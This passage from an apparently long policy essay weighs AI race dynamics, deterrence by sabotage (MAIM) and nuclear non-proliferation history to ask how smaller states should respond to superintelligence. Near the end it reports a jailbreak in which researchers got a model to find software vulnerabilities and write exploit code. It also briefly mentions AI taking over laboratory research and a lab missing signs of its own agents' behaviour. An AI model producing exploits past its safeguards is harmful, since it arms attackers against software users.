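Between the two thresholds, the states pause only if they trust each other. The first row describes bitter enemies who have a good idea of what it takes to win. Even they would keep a moratorium without trusting each other if each thought losing control was about nine times as bad as winning was good. Greater uncertainty or a smaller prize lowers both thresholds.

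When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other races, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and has the most to lose from an accident. The follower races because cutting corners is its best chance of winning. This suggests that a moratorium has to offer something to the country that is behind.

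The model is less useful for understanding countries that are much further behind. It assumes that taking part costs nothing, so even a state with a tiny chance of winning would race against a paused rival unless *C* were above about 4.2. In reality, Canada would have to spend billions to take part. Roussel and colleagues also expect that adding more players would make a stable moratorium less likely, so a smaller state's entry could do harm even if its programme were perfectly safe.

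The paper shows that racing isn't always in a state's interest, but it doesn't show that pausing is in any state's interest now. Its 15% figure comes from opinion surveys, nobody can measure *C*, and nobody knows how to make a pause perfectly safe. In the model, states that pause still have a chance of building superintelligence, so a pause is closer to slow, careful development than to a lasting ban. The game also has only one round, whereas real governments could change course after seeing what their rivals were doing.

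Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, President Joe Biden's since-revoked 2023 executive order and a declaration signed by 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit that year. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show whether any government has crossed a threshold. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

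### Do leaders believe they are in a race?

The case for racing assumes that a rival is racing too. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public words and actions. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes the claim that China is racing almost entirely to people connected with the United States. Mazarr notes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

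China could be hiding a programme, and some of its companies are openly ambitious. Roussel and colleagues mention that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, along with more than $53 billion in investment. But Americans have overestimated a rival before. In the late 1950s many feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles, fewer than the United States, but the fear had already helped speed up the American build-up.

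The American debate changed in September 2026. Two years earlier, Amodei had wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", as Katzke and Futerman recall. Now he called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman and Musk agreed. They sounded like players in a trust dilemma, willing to slow down if their rivals did too. None of them proposed to stop, and a shared limit on pace would suit companies already ahead. But anyone who thought racing was best whatever their rivals did would have no reason to ask for a limit.

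Trump refused to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" He may think *x* in the game is small, or he may want to win mainly for economic reasons, in which case the argument about superintelligence hardly applies to him.

Trump's policy has been less consistent than his rhetoric about a race. His administration has repeatedly loosened controls on the sale of advanced chips and allowed Nvidia's H200 to go to China under certain conditions. In 1946 no American president would have sold Stalin equipment for a bomb. A government that believed second place meant ruin would hardly sell its rival the means to catch up, so American leaders seem not to fully believe their own talk of a race. That talk could still do harm. Rendall and colleagues fear that China will start racing if it becomes convinced that the United States already is.

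### Deterrence by sabotage

Perhaps states that will not hold back voluntarily could force one another to. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's AI project if it threatened that power's survival. Their proposal is meant to make such sabotage less chaotic.

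Deterrence would work roughly as follows. China's spies and satellites watch American laboratories for signs that AI systems have begun to design their successors without human help. China then warns the United States that it will not tolerate this. If the work continues, China disrupts it, perhaps with a cyberattack that corrupts a training run. If that fails, China escalates. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists possible steps, from cutting cables and damaging power supplies to missile strikes and even a nuclear explosion high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across the country. The United States could do the same to China, so each side should prefer to slow down and accept inspections.

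MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but Mazarr argues that it reverses the older idea. Cold War deterrence left neither side anything to gain by striking first, whereas MAIM calls for striking first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept the difference. They compare MAIM to American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme, and say it only has to hold for some years, until states can reach an agreement they can verify.

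#### Can rivals see what is happening?

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is difficult because states can't easily observe their rivals' AI progress. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that security at most laboratories is so lax that a capable state could find out a great deal.

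However, a foreign spy who gains access to a laboratory's files may not understand them. Even OpenAI failed to act on early signs of what its own agents were doing. The spy would have to interpret such signs correctly and then persuade a president to risk war over them.

#### Where is the red line?

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that nuclear deterrence is effective partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line for AI, the point at which a large number of AI systems are developing the next generation entirely by themselves. They add that a threat can work without a precise trigger. The United States has never said exactly how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has tested the threat by taking down its power grid.

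This is a fair defence of some vagueness. But the power grid goes dark on a particular day, whereas AI takes over research gradually. If AI did 95% of a laboratory's work and two people approved each experiment, its managers could truthfully say that humans were still in charge. Delaney notes that a state could approach a red line in steps so small that its rival never found a good moment to act.

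#### Is there enough time?

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) identifies a key assumption of MAIM, that rivals can detect a dangerous level of progress and stop it before anyone builds an AI smarter than humans. Hendrycks and Khoja say that David Abecassis, who wrote the paper, fears the last stage of that progress could take days or weeks. They reply that most projections put it at months or years, and that inspections could support an earlier red line.

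A government with a year's warning could collect evidence, threaten, negotiate and try a limited cyberattack, but with only three weeks it might have to choose between doing nothing and launching missiles. Setting the threshold for acting much earlier gives governments more time, but the target may then be an ordinary commercial project. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side anxiously watching the other.

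#### Could a state hide its project?

Hendrycks and Khoja think frontier data centres are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that protecting them would take time a state needed for research. Their argument is strong for now, but it would be weaker if projects were smaller or more scattered.

Sabotage can also encourage concealment. In 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, which gave Iraq a reason to hide its nuclear work. Iraq then put far more money and people into the secret programme that inspectors found after the Gulf War.

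#### Would the threat work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja report their argument, a state loses its AI programme whether it gives in or ignores the threat, so it might as well continue. The losses are not quite equal, since a state that gives in keeps its data centres and can use them for something else. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a state determined to go on might avoid the riskiest methods and would have to spend money on defence.

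Mazarr also doubts that either superpower could destroy hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks computing is currently centralised enough that sabotage would be fairly easy. They may both be right, because delaying one project for six months is much easier than destroying a country's AI industry.

Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if America alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. This result is very sensitive to the guesses. It would be 51% if each guess were 80%, and 12.5% if each were 50%. Even 25% seems high for a chain of events that ends with a nuclear power giving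 in after an attack, but it is not low enough to ignore.

Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM might want the United States not to aim for the strongest cybersecurity, so that China could see what American AI projects were doing and stop them without using missiles. But the same weaknesses would help criminals and terrorists steal the models.

Mazarr proposes that the superpowers promise not to attack each other's AI projects, stay roughly level in AI and prepare their societies for a series of smaller shocks. He expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, so no single moment would be worth starting a war over. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want the United States to focus on avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. If Mazarr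 is wrong about gradual progress, promises and preparations such as stronger power grids may not be enough. But a smaller state could make many of the same preparations without matching the superpowers' AI models.

### Participants or targets?

MAIM is mostly about the United States and China, but a few smaller states could take part. Russia is the most important of these. It is far behind in AI but has a huge nuclear arsenal and skilled hackers. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage AI projects because it cannot compete in building them. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that Russia might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

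Smaller countries are also capable of covert sabotage. Most experts believe that Israel worked with the United States on Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Canada or the Netherlands could probably damage a data centre with a cyberattack, but they lack a way to deter retaliation. A country that relies on the United States for its defence is also unlikely to threaten American laboratories, however worried it is about losing control of AI.

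A few smaller states could interfere with AI projects without damaging anything. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the supply chain for AI hardware is so fragile that powerful states could block it for months or years. The Netherlands could refuse to maintain ASML's machines, and Taiwan could stop shipping chips. Either step would slow the growth of computing power, but chips already in data centres would keep working, so it would do little to stop a project weeks from success.

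Far more countries could become targets. Katzke and Futerman expect a preemptive attack to aim at data centres and chip factories, which would put Taiwan at risk. American companies are also building very large data centres abroad, including in the United Arab Emirates. An attacker that wanted to slow an American project without killing Americans might prefer to hit a site in a third country, particularly one without a nuclear-armed ally. A smaller state that had welcomed a data centre for its jobs and investment could therefore be the least risky place to attack.

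Countries need not all refuse to host data centres. Most data centres serve ordinary customers, and no state has much reason to bomb a building that processes hospital records. A site that trains frontier models is a more likely target, and the host country may not know which kind it has. Before supplying land and electricity, the host could insist that the owner tell it when a frontier training run starts, and ask the owner's government what it would do if someone attacked the site.

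## How did smaller states respond to the atomic bomb?

After 1945, governments that could not match the superpowers had to decide whether to build a few bombs themselves. A small arsenal might deter an invader, but it would cost a lot, anger the superpowers and give an enemy something to attack. Several states began developing bombs and then stopped, and treaties had less to do with those decisions than one might expect.

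### Sweden and Switzerland

Sweden was neutral and lay close to the Soviet Union. Within weeks of Hiroshima its military leaders asked scientists how the country might use the new weapon, as Jonter recounts in *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (2019). Sweden then designed its civilian nuclear programme so that it could also supply a military one, with reactors that ran on natural uranium and could make plutonium for weapons. By 1955 defence scientists had concluded that they could build a bomb once they had the plutonium. They planned for 100 tactical weapons, mainly for use against an invading army.

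Tage Erlander, Sweden's prime minister from 1946 to 1969, at first favoured the bomb, but his party was split. In 1956 he persuaded it to postpone the decision, and Sweden went on postponing for more than a decade. Parliament paid for "protection" research, officially to defend against nuclear attack, and scientists used it as cover for studying weapon designs. The delay also gave opponents time to organise. In 1957, 40% of Swedes supported a Swedish bomb and 36% opposed it. By 1965, 17% supported it and 69% opposed it.

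Meanwhile the bomb was becoming less attractive to the armed forces. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared that the bomb would take money from its new fighter aircraft. The United States cut the price of enriched uranium for buyers who promised not to use it for weapons, which made American-style reactors cheaper to run than Sweden's own design. It is also harder to get weapons-grade material from their used fuel. Erlander came to think that a bomb would make Sweden more vulnerable.

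A nuclear umbrella, also called extended deterrence, is normally a nuclear state's promise to defend an ally with its own weapons. Sweden had no formal promise of protection. A secret American policy paper of 1960 said the United States should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden, but Jonter finds no evidence that Washington told the Swedish government. Swedish officers nevertheless came to believe that they were under the American umbrella, which made it easier for them to give up the bomb. Sweden signed the NPT in 1968.

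Switzerland, also neutral, went further in public. In 1958, less than two years after Soviet tanks crushed an uprising in Hungary, its government declared that the army needed the most effective weapons, including nuclear ones. According to Stussi-Lauterburg's *Historical Outline on the Question of Swiss Nuclear Armament* (1996), which is based partly on internal government files, the government also feared that West Germany would get the bomb. In 1962 about 65% of voters rejected a ban on nuclear weapons. Two years later, military planners wanted 50 bombs, each at least four times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

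The *Foreign Affairs* article that Minval translated says that Sweden and Switzerland gave up on the bomb because of the cost, but the Swiss figures suggest that Switzerland could have afforded it. In 1963 planners estimated that a uranium bomb programme would cost 720 million francs over 35 years, less than the 871 million the government had requested for 100 Mirage fighter jets. In April 1964 the government asked parliament for another 576 million for the jets. The same day, the chief of the general staff applied for 20 million francs for uranium prospecting and weapons research, but got only one expert. A parliamentary investigation found that the government had misled parliament, and after the Mirage affair nobody could easily ask it for the money to build a bomb.

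Switzerland signed the NPT in 1969, under pressure from the superpowers according to the Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019). A committee kept the option of a nuclear weapon open on paper until 1988. It met less than twice a year and repeatedly discussed how to buy and store uranium. Nobody mentioned that the government already had five and a half tonnes in a powder factory, a stock that a magazine had reported in 1958.

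### South Korea and Taiwan

South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for protection against communist rivals, and both sought the bomb when they began to doubt that protection. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea. The country's military ruler, President Park Chung-hee, then started a secret weapons programme, Project 890, according to *Stopping Korea Going Nuclear, Part I* (Burr, 2017), a collection of declassified American records. He arranged to buy a French reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. The South Korean ambassador argued that the plant was too small for weapons, but he called it a "devastating" point when an American official told him that the plant could produce 20 kg of plutonium a year, enough for about three Nagasaki-type bombs.

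Washington pressed South Korea's suppliers as well as Park. France was willing to see the French plant deal cancelled if its company was compensated. Canada insisted that South Korea ratify the NPT before buying a Canadian reactor, and South Korea ratified it in April 1975. A document in the National Security Archive shows that American officials warned that Congress was unlikely to approve credits for South Korea unless it gave up the plant. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, according to a CIA report described in *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb*.

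Taiwan wanted to be able to build a bomb within a few months, presumably too fast for Beijing or Washington to intervene, according to The Diplomat's *Taiwan’s 20th Century Brush With a Nuclear Capability* (2019). China had tested a bomb in 1964, and the United States was seeking better relations with China. Canada had sold Taiwan a research reactor of the same type that produced the plutonium for India's first nuclear explosion, and the CIA estimated that Taiwan's reactor could make enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

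*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes how the United States secretly confronted Taiwan in 1976, 1977 and 1978 and sent experts to inspect Taiwanese laboratories. Premier Chiang Ching-kuo complained that Washington treated Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate". He gave way each time, though some work continued. In January 1988 the deputy director of Taiwan's nuclear research institute, who had been informing the Americans, secretly left the island with their help. Washington then made Taiwan shut down the reactor.

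South Korea more or less gave up the bomb in return for American protection, since most of the American troops stayed. Taiwan's case was much less of a trade, because the United States broke off formal relations in 1979 and ended their defence treaty a year later. Taiwan gave in because it had no other protector. An ally can therefore keep a smaller state from building the bomb even while its own commitment to that state is weakening.

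South Korea's restraint is also not permanent. The Diplomat's *South Korea's First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) cites a survey in which nearly 77% of South Koreans thought their country needed nuclear weapons. South Korean sources cited by Burr suggest that the country could make a testable device in six to nine months.

### Japan keeps the option

Japan's government also felt threatened by China's bomb. In January 1965 Prime Minister Eisaku Sato obtained President Lyndon Johnson's assurance that the United States would defend Japan, and in 1967 he declared that Japan would not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. His government also commissioned secret studies, which concluded that Japan could build a bomb but would alarm its neighbours and spend a great deal without becoming much safer. Japan ratified the NPT in 1976.

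Japan nevertheless kept the technology. It stores more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, under international inspection, which is enough for about a thousand bombs by the IAEA's estimate. Having the skills and materials to build a bomb quickly, without building one, is called nuclear latency. It gives Japan some insurance if American protection fails, and gives the United States a reason to keep that protection credible. But it also made other states want the same capability. When American diplomats told South Korea to cancel its reprocessing plant, the acting foreign minister objected that Japan was doing "the same thing". The American ambassador replied that Korea was divided, that the plant would affect the balance of power, and that Japan opposed it too, according to The Korea Times (2008).

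### South Africa dismantles six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them all. In *Speech by South African President F.W. De Klerk to a Joint Session* (1993), De Klerk told parliament that the government had decided to build them in 1974 because it feared Soviet expansion in southern Africa. Cuban troops arrived in neighbouring Angola the following year, and South Africa, isolated over apartheid, could not count on outside help. The government did not intend to use the weapons. In a serious crisis, it planned to reveal them privately to a major power such as the United States, hoping to persuade that country to intervene.

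South Africa had finished six of seven planned nuclear weapons when F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989. By then Cuba had agreed to withdraw 50,000 troops from Angola and the Cold War was ending. De Klerk said the weapons had become an obstacle to better foreign relations. According to NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types*, he ordered their destruction on 26 February 1990. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991, and inspectors confirmed in 1993 that the programme was gone.

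Babbage, in *White Elephants*, argues that the white government's real motive was to keep the bomb from a future government of the African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid. The timing fits her explanation, since de Klerk had lifted the ban on the ANC earlier that February. But he had decided in late 1989 to close the plant that enriched the uranium, when the foreign threat was already receding, so the dates don't show which motive mattered more. When he explained himself to parliament, de Klerk was also unlikely to say that he did not trust his successors.

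### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

In the 1970s Argentina and Brazil were military dictatorships outside the NPT, and each was developing nuclear technology that international inspectors did not check. They were also quarrelling over dams on the Paraná river. West German diplomats suggested a South American inspection agency in 1974, and Paul Findley, an American congressman, suggested in 1977 that the two countries inspect each other. Brazil rejected both ideas. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025) quotes a handwritten note in which Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, wrote that nuclear cooperation with Argentina would have to wait until the two countries had resolved "pending issues", including the dam at Itaipu.

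Brazil and Argentina settled their dam dispute in 1979. In 1982 Brazil quietly helped Argentina during the Falklands War, and by 1985 both countries had civilian presidents. Their engineers, who had kept in touch even when relations were at their worst, worked out a common system of accounts for nuclear material. In 1991 the two governments founded an agency, ABACC, to check those accounts.

*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes how ABACC, the joint nuclear inspection agency of Argentina and Brazil, sends Argentine specialists to inspect Brazilian plants and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones. The inspectors normally work in their own country's nuclear industry, so they know the equipment well. Because ABACC has no laboratory, it may send a Brazilian sample to Argentina for analysis, or the reverse. The agency costs about $5 million a year. In 2020 it carried out 114 inspections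 and 70 visits to check facility designs. One of its directors told Dunlap that trust began among the engineers and only later reached the politicians.

Neither country had needed a nuclear ally to protect it from the other. The two governments had already stopped treating each other as likely enemies by the time they let inspectors in, so the inspections did not end their rivalry.

### The states that built anyway

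Pakistan lost more than half its population in December 1971, when India's army helped East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh. Pakistan's alliance with the United States had not prevented this. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the new president, asked his scientists for a bomb a few weeks later, and India's nuclear test in 1974 made the work more urgent. France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan could enrich uranium with the centrifuge designs Khan had brought from the Netherlands. The United States cut off aid in 1979, then restored the aid when it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet forces in Afghanistan. Pakistan tested its bombs in 1998.

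North Korea's main protector, the Soviet Union, recognised South Korea in 1990 and collapsed the next year. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal broke down in 2002, after years of delay and an American accusation that North Korea was secretly enriching uranium. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006, and its officials have since pointed to Libya, whose leader Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and died in 2011 after a rebellion that NATO aircraft supported.

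India and Israel also built the bomb without a great power's firm promise to defend them. American pressure worked much less well on these states than on South Korea. The United States needed Pakistan's cooperation, and it had little trade or aid to withdraw from North Korea, whose rulers had stayed in power through a famine.

### What smaller states did together

Ireland had no nuclear programme and belonged to no military alliance. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the United Nations General Assembly to recognise the danger of more countries getting the bomb. In a trial vote on one paragraph, 37 countries voted in favour and none against, but 44 abstained, so he withdrew the proposal. He returned with new versions in 1959, when the Soviet bloc abstained, and in 1960, when the United States and most of its allies did. In December 1961 the Assembly unanimously adopted a resolution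 asking nuclear states not to hand over control of their weapons and other states not to acquire any. These became the core commitments of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Ireland was the first country to sign.

Aiken succeeded partly because he persisted and partly because he asked for something that both superpowers came to want and that did not require either to give up weapons.

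Latin American states instead agreed to the Treaty of Tlatelolco in 1967, a few years after the Cuban missile crisis had brought nuclear weapons to the region. The treaty prohibits members from developing or hosting nuclear weapons. The five nuclear powers under the NPT later promised not to use nuclear weapons against Tlatelolco's members. Argentina and Brazil helped negotiate the treaty but did not accept its full obligations until 1994. Dunlap counts 114 countries in this and later nuclear-weapon-free zones. ABACC's directors think these zones are easier to join than a strict inspection system.

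A nuclear-weapon-free zone has little power over outside states. During the Falklands War, Britain sent nuclear-powered submarines to the South Atlantic, and many Latin American governments suspected the submarines carried nuclear weapons. The organisation that oversees the treaty condemned their presence but could not remove them.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, adopted by 122 states in 2017, bans the weapons for all states, including those that already have them. No nuclear-armed state has joined, nor has any country that relies on American nuclear protection, and the treaty has not yet led to the removal of any warheads. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons as disreputable as chemical ones, which may take decades.

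Denmark and Norway pressed for disarmament while relying on other countries' nuclear weapons, according to Brodén, Jonter and Rosengren (2025) in *Nuclear arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament in the Nordic region*. Sweden voted for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons but never signed it, and later joined NATO. Wennstrom, a columnist who wants Sweden to have the bomb, reports that the newspaper Dagens Nyheter has called for a national discussion of whether Sweden should rely on French nuclear weapons or acquire its own, perhaps with other Nordic countries.

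### What made it tolerable to go without?

Smaller states found it easier to go without the bomb under four conditions: they had credible protection, a bomb cost a lot to build, they lost few civilian benefits by not building one, and they could check that their neighbours weren't building one either. The table compares three of these conditions.

| State | Outside protection | Main cost of building or keeping the bomb | Could it verify its rival's restraint? |
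|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Assumed, never promised | Money for other weapons | No |
| Switzerland | None promised | Money and parliament's trust | Partly, once West Germany joined the NPT |
| South Korea | Promised but doubted | American support | No |
| Taiwan | Weakening | American support | No |
| Japan | Promised | Money and neighbours' alarm | No |
| South Africa | None | Continued isolation | Partly, as Cuban troops left |
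| Argentina and Brazil | None | Suspicion and less access to technology | Yes, from 1991 |
| Pakistan | Failed in 1971 | Aid and scarce money | No |
| North Korea | Faded after 1990 | Sanctions and scarce money | No |

No state had all these conditions, and a state could do without protection if the threat faded. Cost mattered much more to a government that had other urgent uses for the money or feared losing an ally than to one that believed its survival was at stake.

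The table leaves out civilian loss because it was small for every state. A country could have power stations, medical isotopes and a modern economy without a bomb. Civilian loss therefore cannot explain why Sweden stopped and Pakistan did not, although the small loss made abstaining easier for both. No state had to give up something its whole economy needed in order to forgo the bomb.

### Do the conditions hold for AI?

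A nuclear umbrella is meant mainly to deter an attack that everyone would notice. An ally offering protection from AI would have to guard against harms that are harder to see and trace, some of which might come from its own companies. Promises can also fail when the danger is obvious. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, which Moscow still controlled, in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022.

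**Cost.** This condition holds for AI, and may hold more strongly than it did for the bomb. In 1968 Swiss officers estimated that 400 warheads would cost 100 to 175 million francs a year for 15 years, or 1.5 to 2.6 billion in total. Those weapons would have remained able to destroy cities for decades, but a frontier model soon loses its lead. Open models are only months behind the best, so a state could spend billions on a model, see a free equivalent within a year, and then have to pay for another. But an AI programme might also earn money from customers, which an arsenal cannot do, so a finance minister may find it easier to justify.

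AI differs most clearly from the bomb in what civilians would lose if their country renounced it, because AI is a general-purpose technology. The country would give up better medical diagnosis, cheaper software and whatever else its competitors learned to do with AI. Hardly any government would agree to that for the sake of non-proliferation.

However, a country can use AI without building a frontier model, much as Sweden could generate nuclear electricity without making its own fuel. Relying on a foreign supplier makes the country less independent. Sweden saved money by switching to American fuel, but this gave Washington more influence over its nuclear plans. When foreign suppliers refused to sell nuclear fuel to South Africa, the country's own enrichment plants kept a power station and a medical-isotope reactor running, according to De Klerk. A state that buys its AI abroad takes the same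 risk as a buyer of foreign fuel, but far more of its economy depends on the supplier.

**Restraint by neighbours.** Argentina and Brazil could reassure each other because they were each other's main rivals and their inspectors could weigh uranium. Inspectors of AI could count chips but not copies of a model. Even perfect inspections between neighbours would not make most smaller states much safer, because their main problem is what the United States and China are doing.

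Keeping open the option to build later, as Japan did with the bomb, is also harder with AI. Japan's plutonium will still be there in fifty years, whether or not anyone works on a bomb. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and researchers with nothing ambitious to build tend to leave for laboratories with more ambitious projects. A smaller state that wants to be able to build advanced AI later must keep buying new chips and giving its researchers serious work.

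## What pressure do smaller states face now?

Sweden's officers wanted a bomb because they feared invasion by the Soviet Union, which already had one. Hardly any government today can name an enemy that threatens it with advanced AI in the same way, but many feel they must join the AI race or fall behind for good. They fear military weakness and exclusion from the new economy, they face demands from allies, and some want the prestige. They are also exposed to harm from AI systems built abroad.

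### How far ahead are the United States and China?

The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*. In 2024 they released 73 of the world's 86 leading AI models, or 85%. According to *Digital swing states*, an opinion article in Hindustan Times, they have nearly 70% of the top AI researchers and investment of hundreds of billions of dollars each. These shares are rough, since nobody has a full inventory of the world's chips and people disagree about which models count as leading.

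A count of models also doesn't reflect how capable they are. The table of test results in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, from late 2026, compares the company's own models only with models from OpenAI and Google. Anthropic chose which models to compare, but it is hard to think of a European, Indian or Japanese model that it should have included. The table has no Chinese model either. BCG (2026), a consultancy, finds that the United States has kept its lead through talent and capital, while China is catching up in compute and follows new developments quickly.

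### What governments are afraid of

Militarily, smaller states fear that a foreign supplier will fail them in wartime. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes how Ukrainian sea drones heading for Russian warships in 2022 lost their connection and washed ashore because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. Nearly four years later, the American company Planet Labs withheld satellite images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. During the same conflict, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, showing that hosting data centres can expose a country to attack.

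These cases are good evidence against depending on one supplier, but they do little to support building a frontier model. Ukraine needed a satellite link that it controlled to keep its drones connected, and even an excellent language model of its own would not have provided one. Similarly, a government that wanted pictures of Iran needed a satellite.

Economic exclusion could happen without anyone intending it. Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery* argues that the more successful AI is for the companies and the country that build it, the more disruption other countries face. Suppose a London bank replaces a customer service firm in Manila with AI from an American company. The bank saves money, and the United States can tax the AI company's profit. The Philippines loses the wages and gets no share of the profit to pay for retraining. A Philippine frontier model would help only if the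 bank chose to buy it.

Smaller states also face pressure from their allies. During the Cold War the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan not to build the bomb, but in AI it mostly wants its allies to take its side. It has recruited them to Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the AI supply chain, and ECFR complains that it has used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions even from Britain. A country that agrees to such demands joins the AI race as a supporter, with little say over its pace.

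Prestige is the hardest motive to document, because no minister cites it when asking for billions. But control over AI has become a fashionable goal. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes how it grew from a niche concern into a widely shared priority. A national model also gives a leader something to announce at a summit, even if nobody uses it. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) uses the term "sovereignty theatre" for claims to sovereignty by countries that do not compete at the frontier.

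### The cut-off of June 2026

In April 2026, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally, so that they could find flaws in their own software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them suppliers of power, water, health care or communications. The countries included India, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Brings Its Most Powerful Mythos AI Model To India*. Each organisation still had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

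A week later Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards, went on general sale.

On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order cited national security without giving details, and that its other models would stay available. Foreign partners that already had the older Mythos Preview may therefore have kept it.

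The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that many weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its own product, but if it is right, the order kept foreigners from using an ability they could also get from a Chinese model.

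On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The same day, OpenAI released its newest models, the GPT-5.6 series, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. There were 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said the government had asked for the limit, and objected to making such a process the long-term default. A foreign customer has even less chance of challenging such a request than of challenging a formal order.

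The controls on Anthropic ended on 30 June, after 18 days. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, telling the company it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Lutnick wrote publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and it promised the government earlier access to future models. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. At the time of its announcement, Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations and was still working with the government on access for foreign partners. OpenAI's models also became generally available later.

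Most foreign customers lost little. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too short a time for a hospital or bank to depend on it, and customers could go back to Anthropic's older models. The reasons for the order were more troubling than its effects. Leicht argues that Washington was responding to a domestic security worry, used export controls because they were the strongest measure available at short notice, and did not seriously consider its allies. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who found it absurd that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep its best models from Britain.

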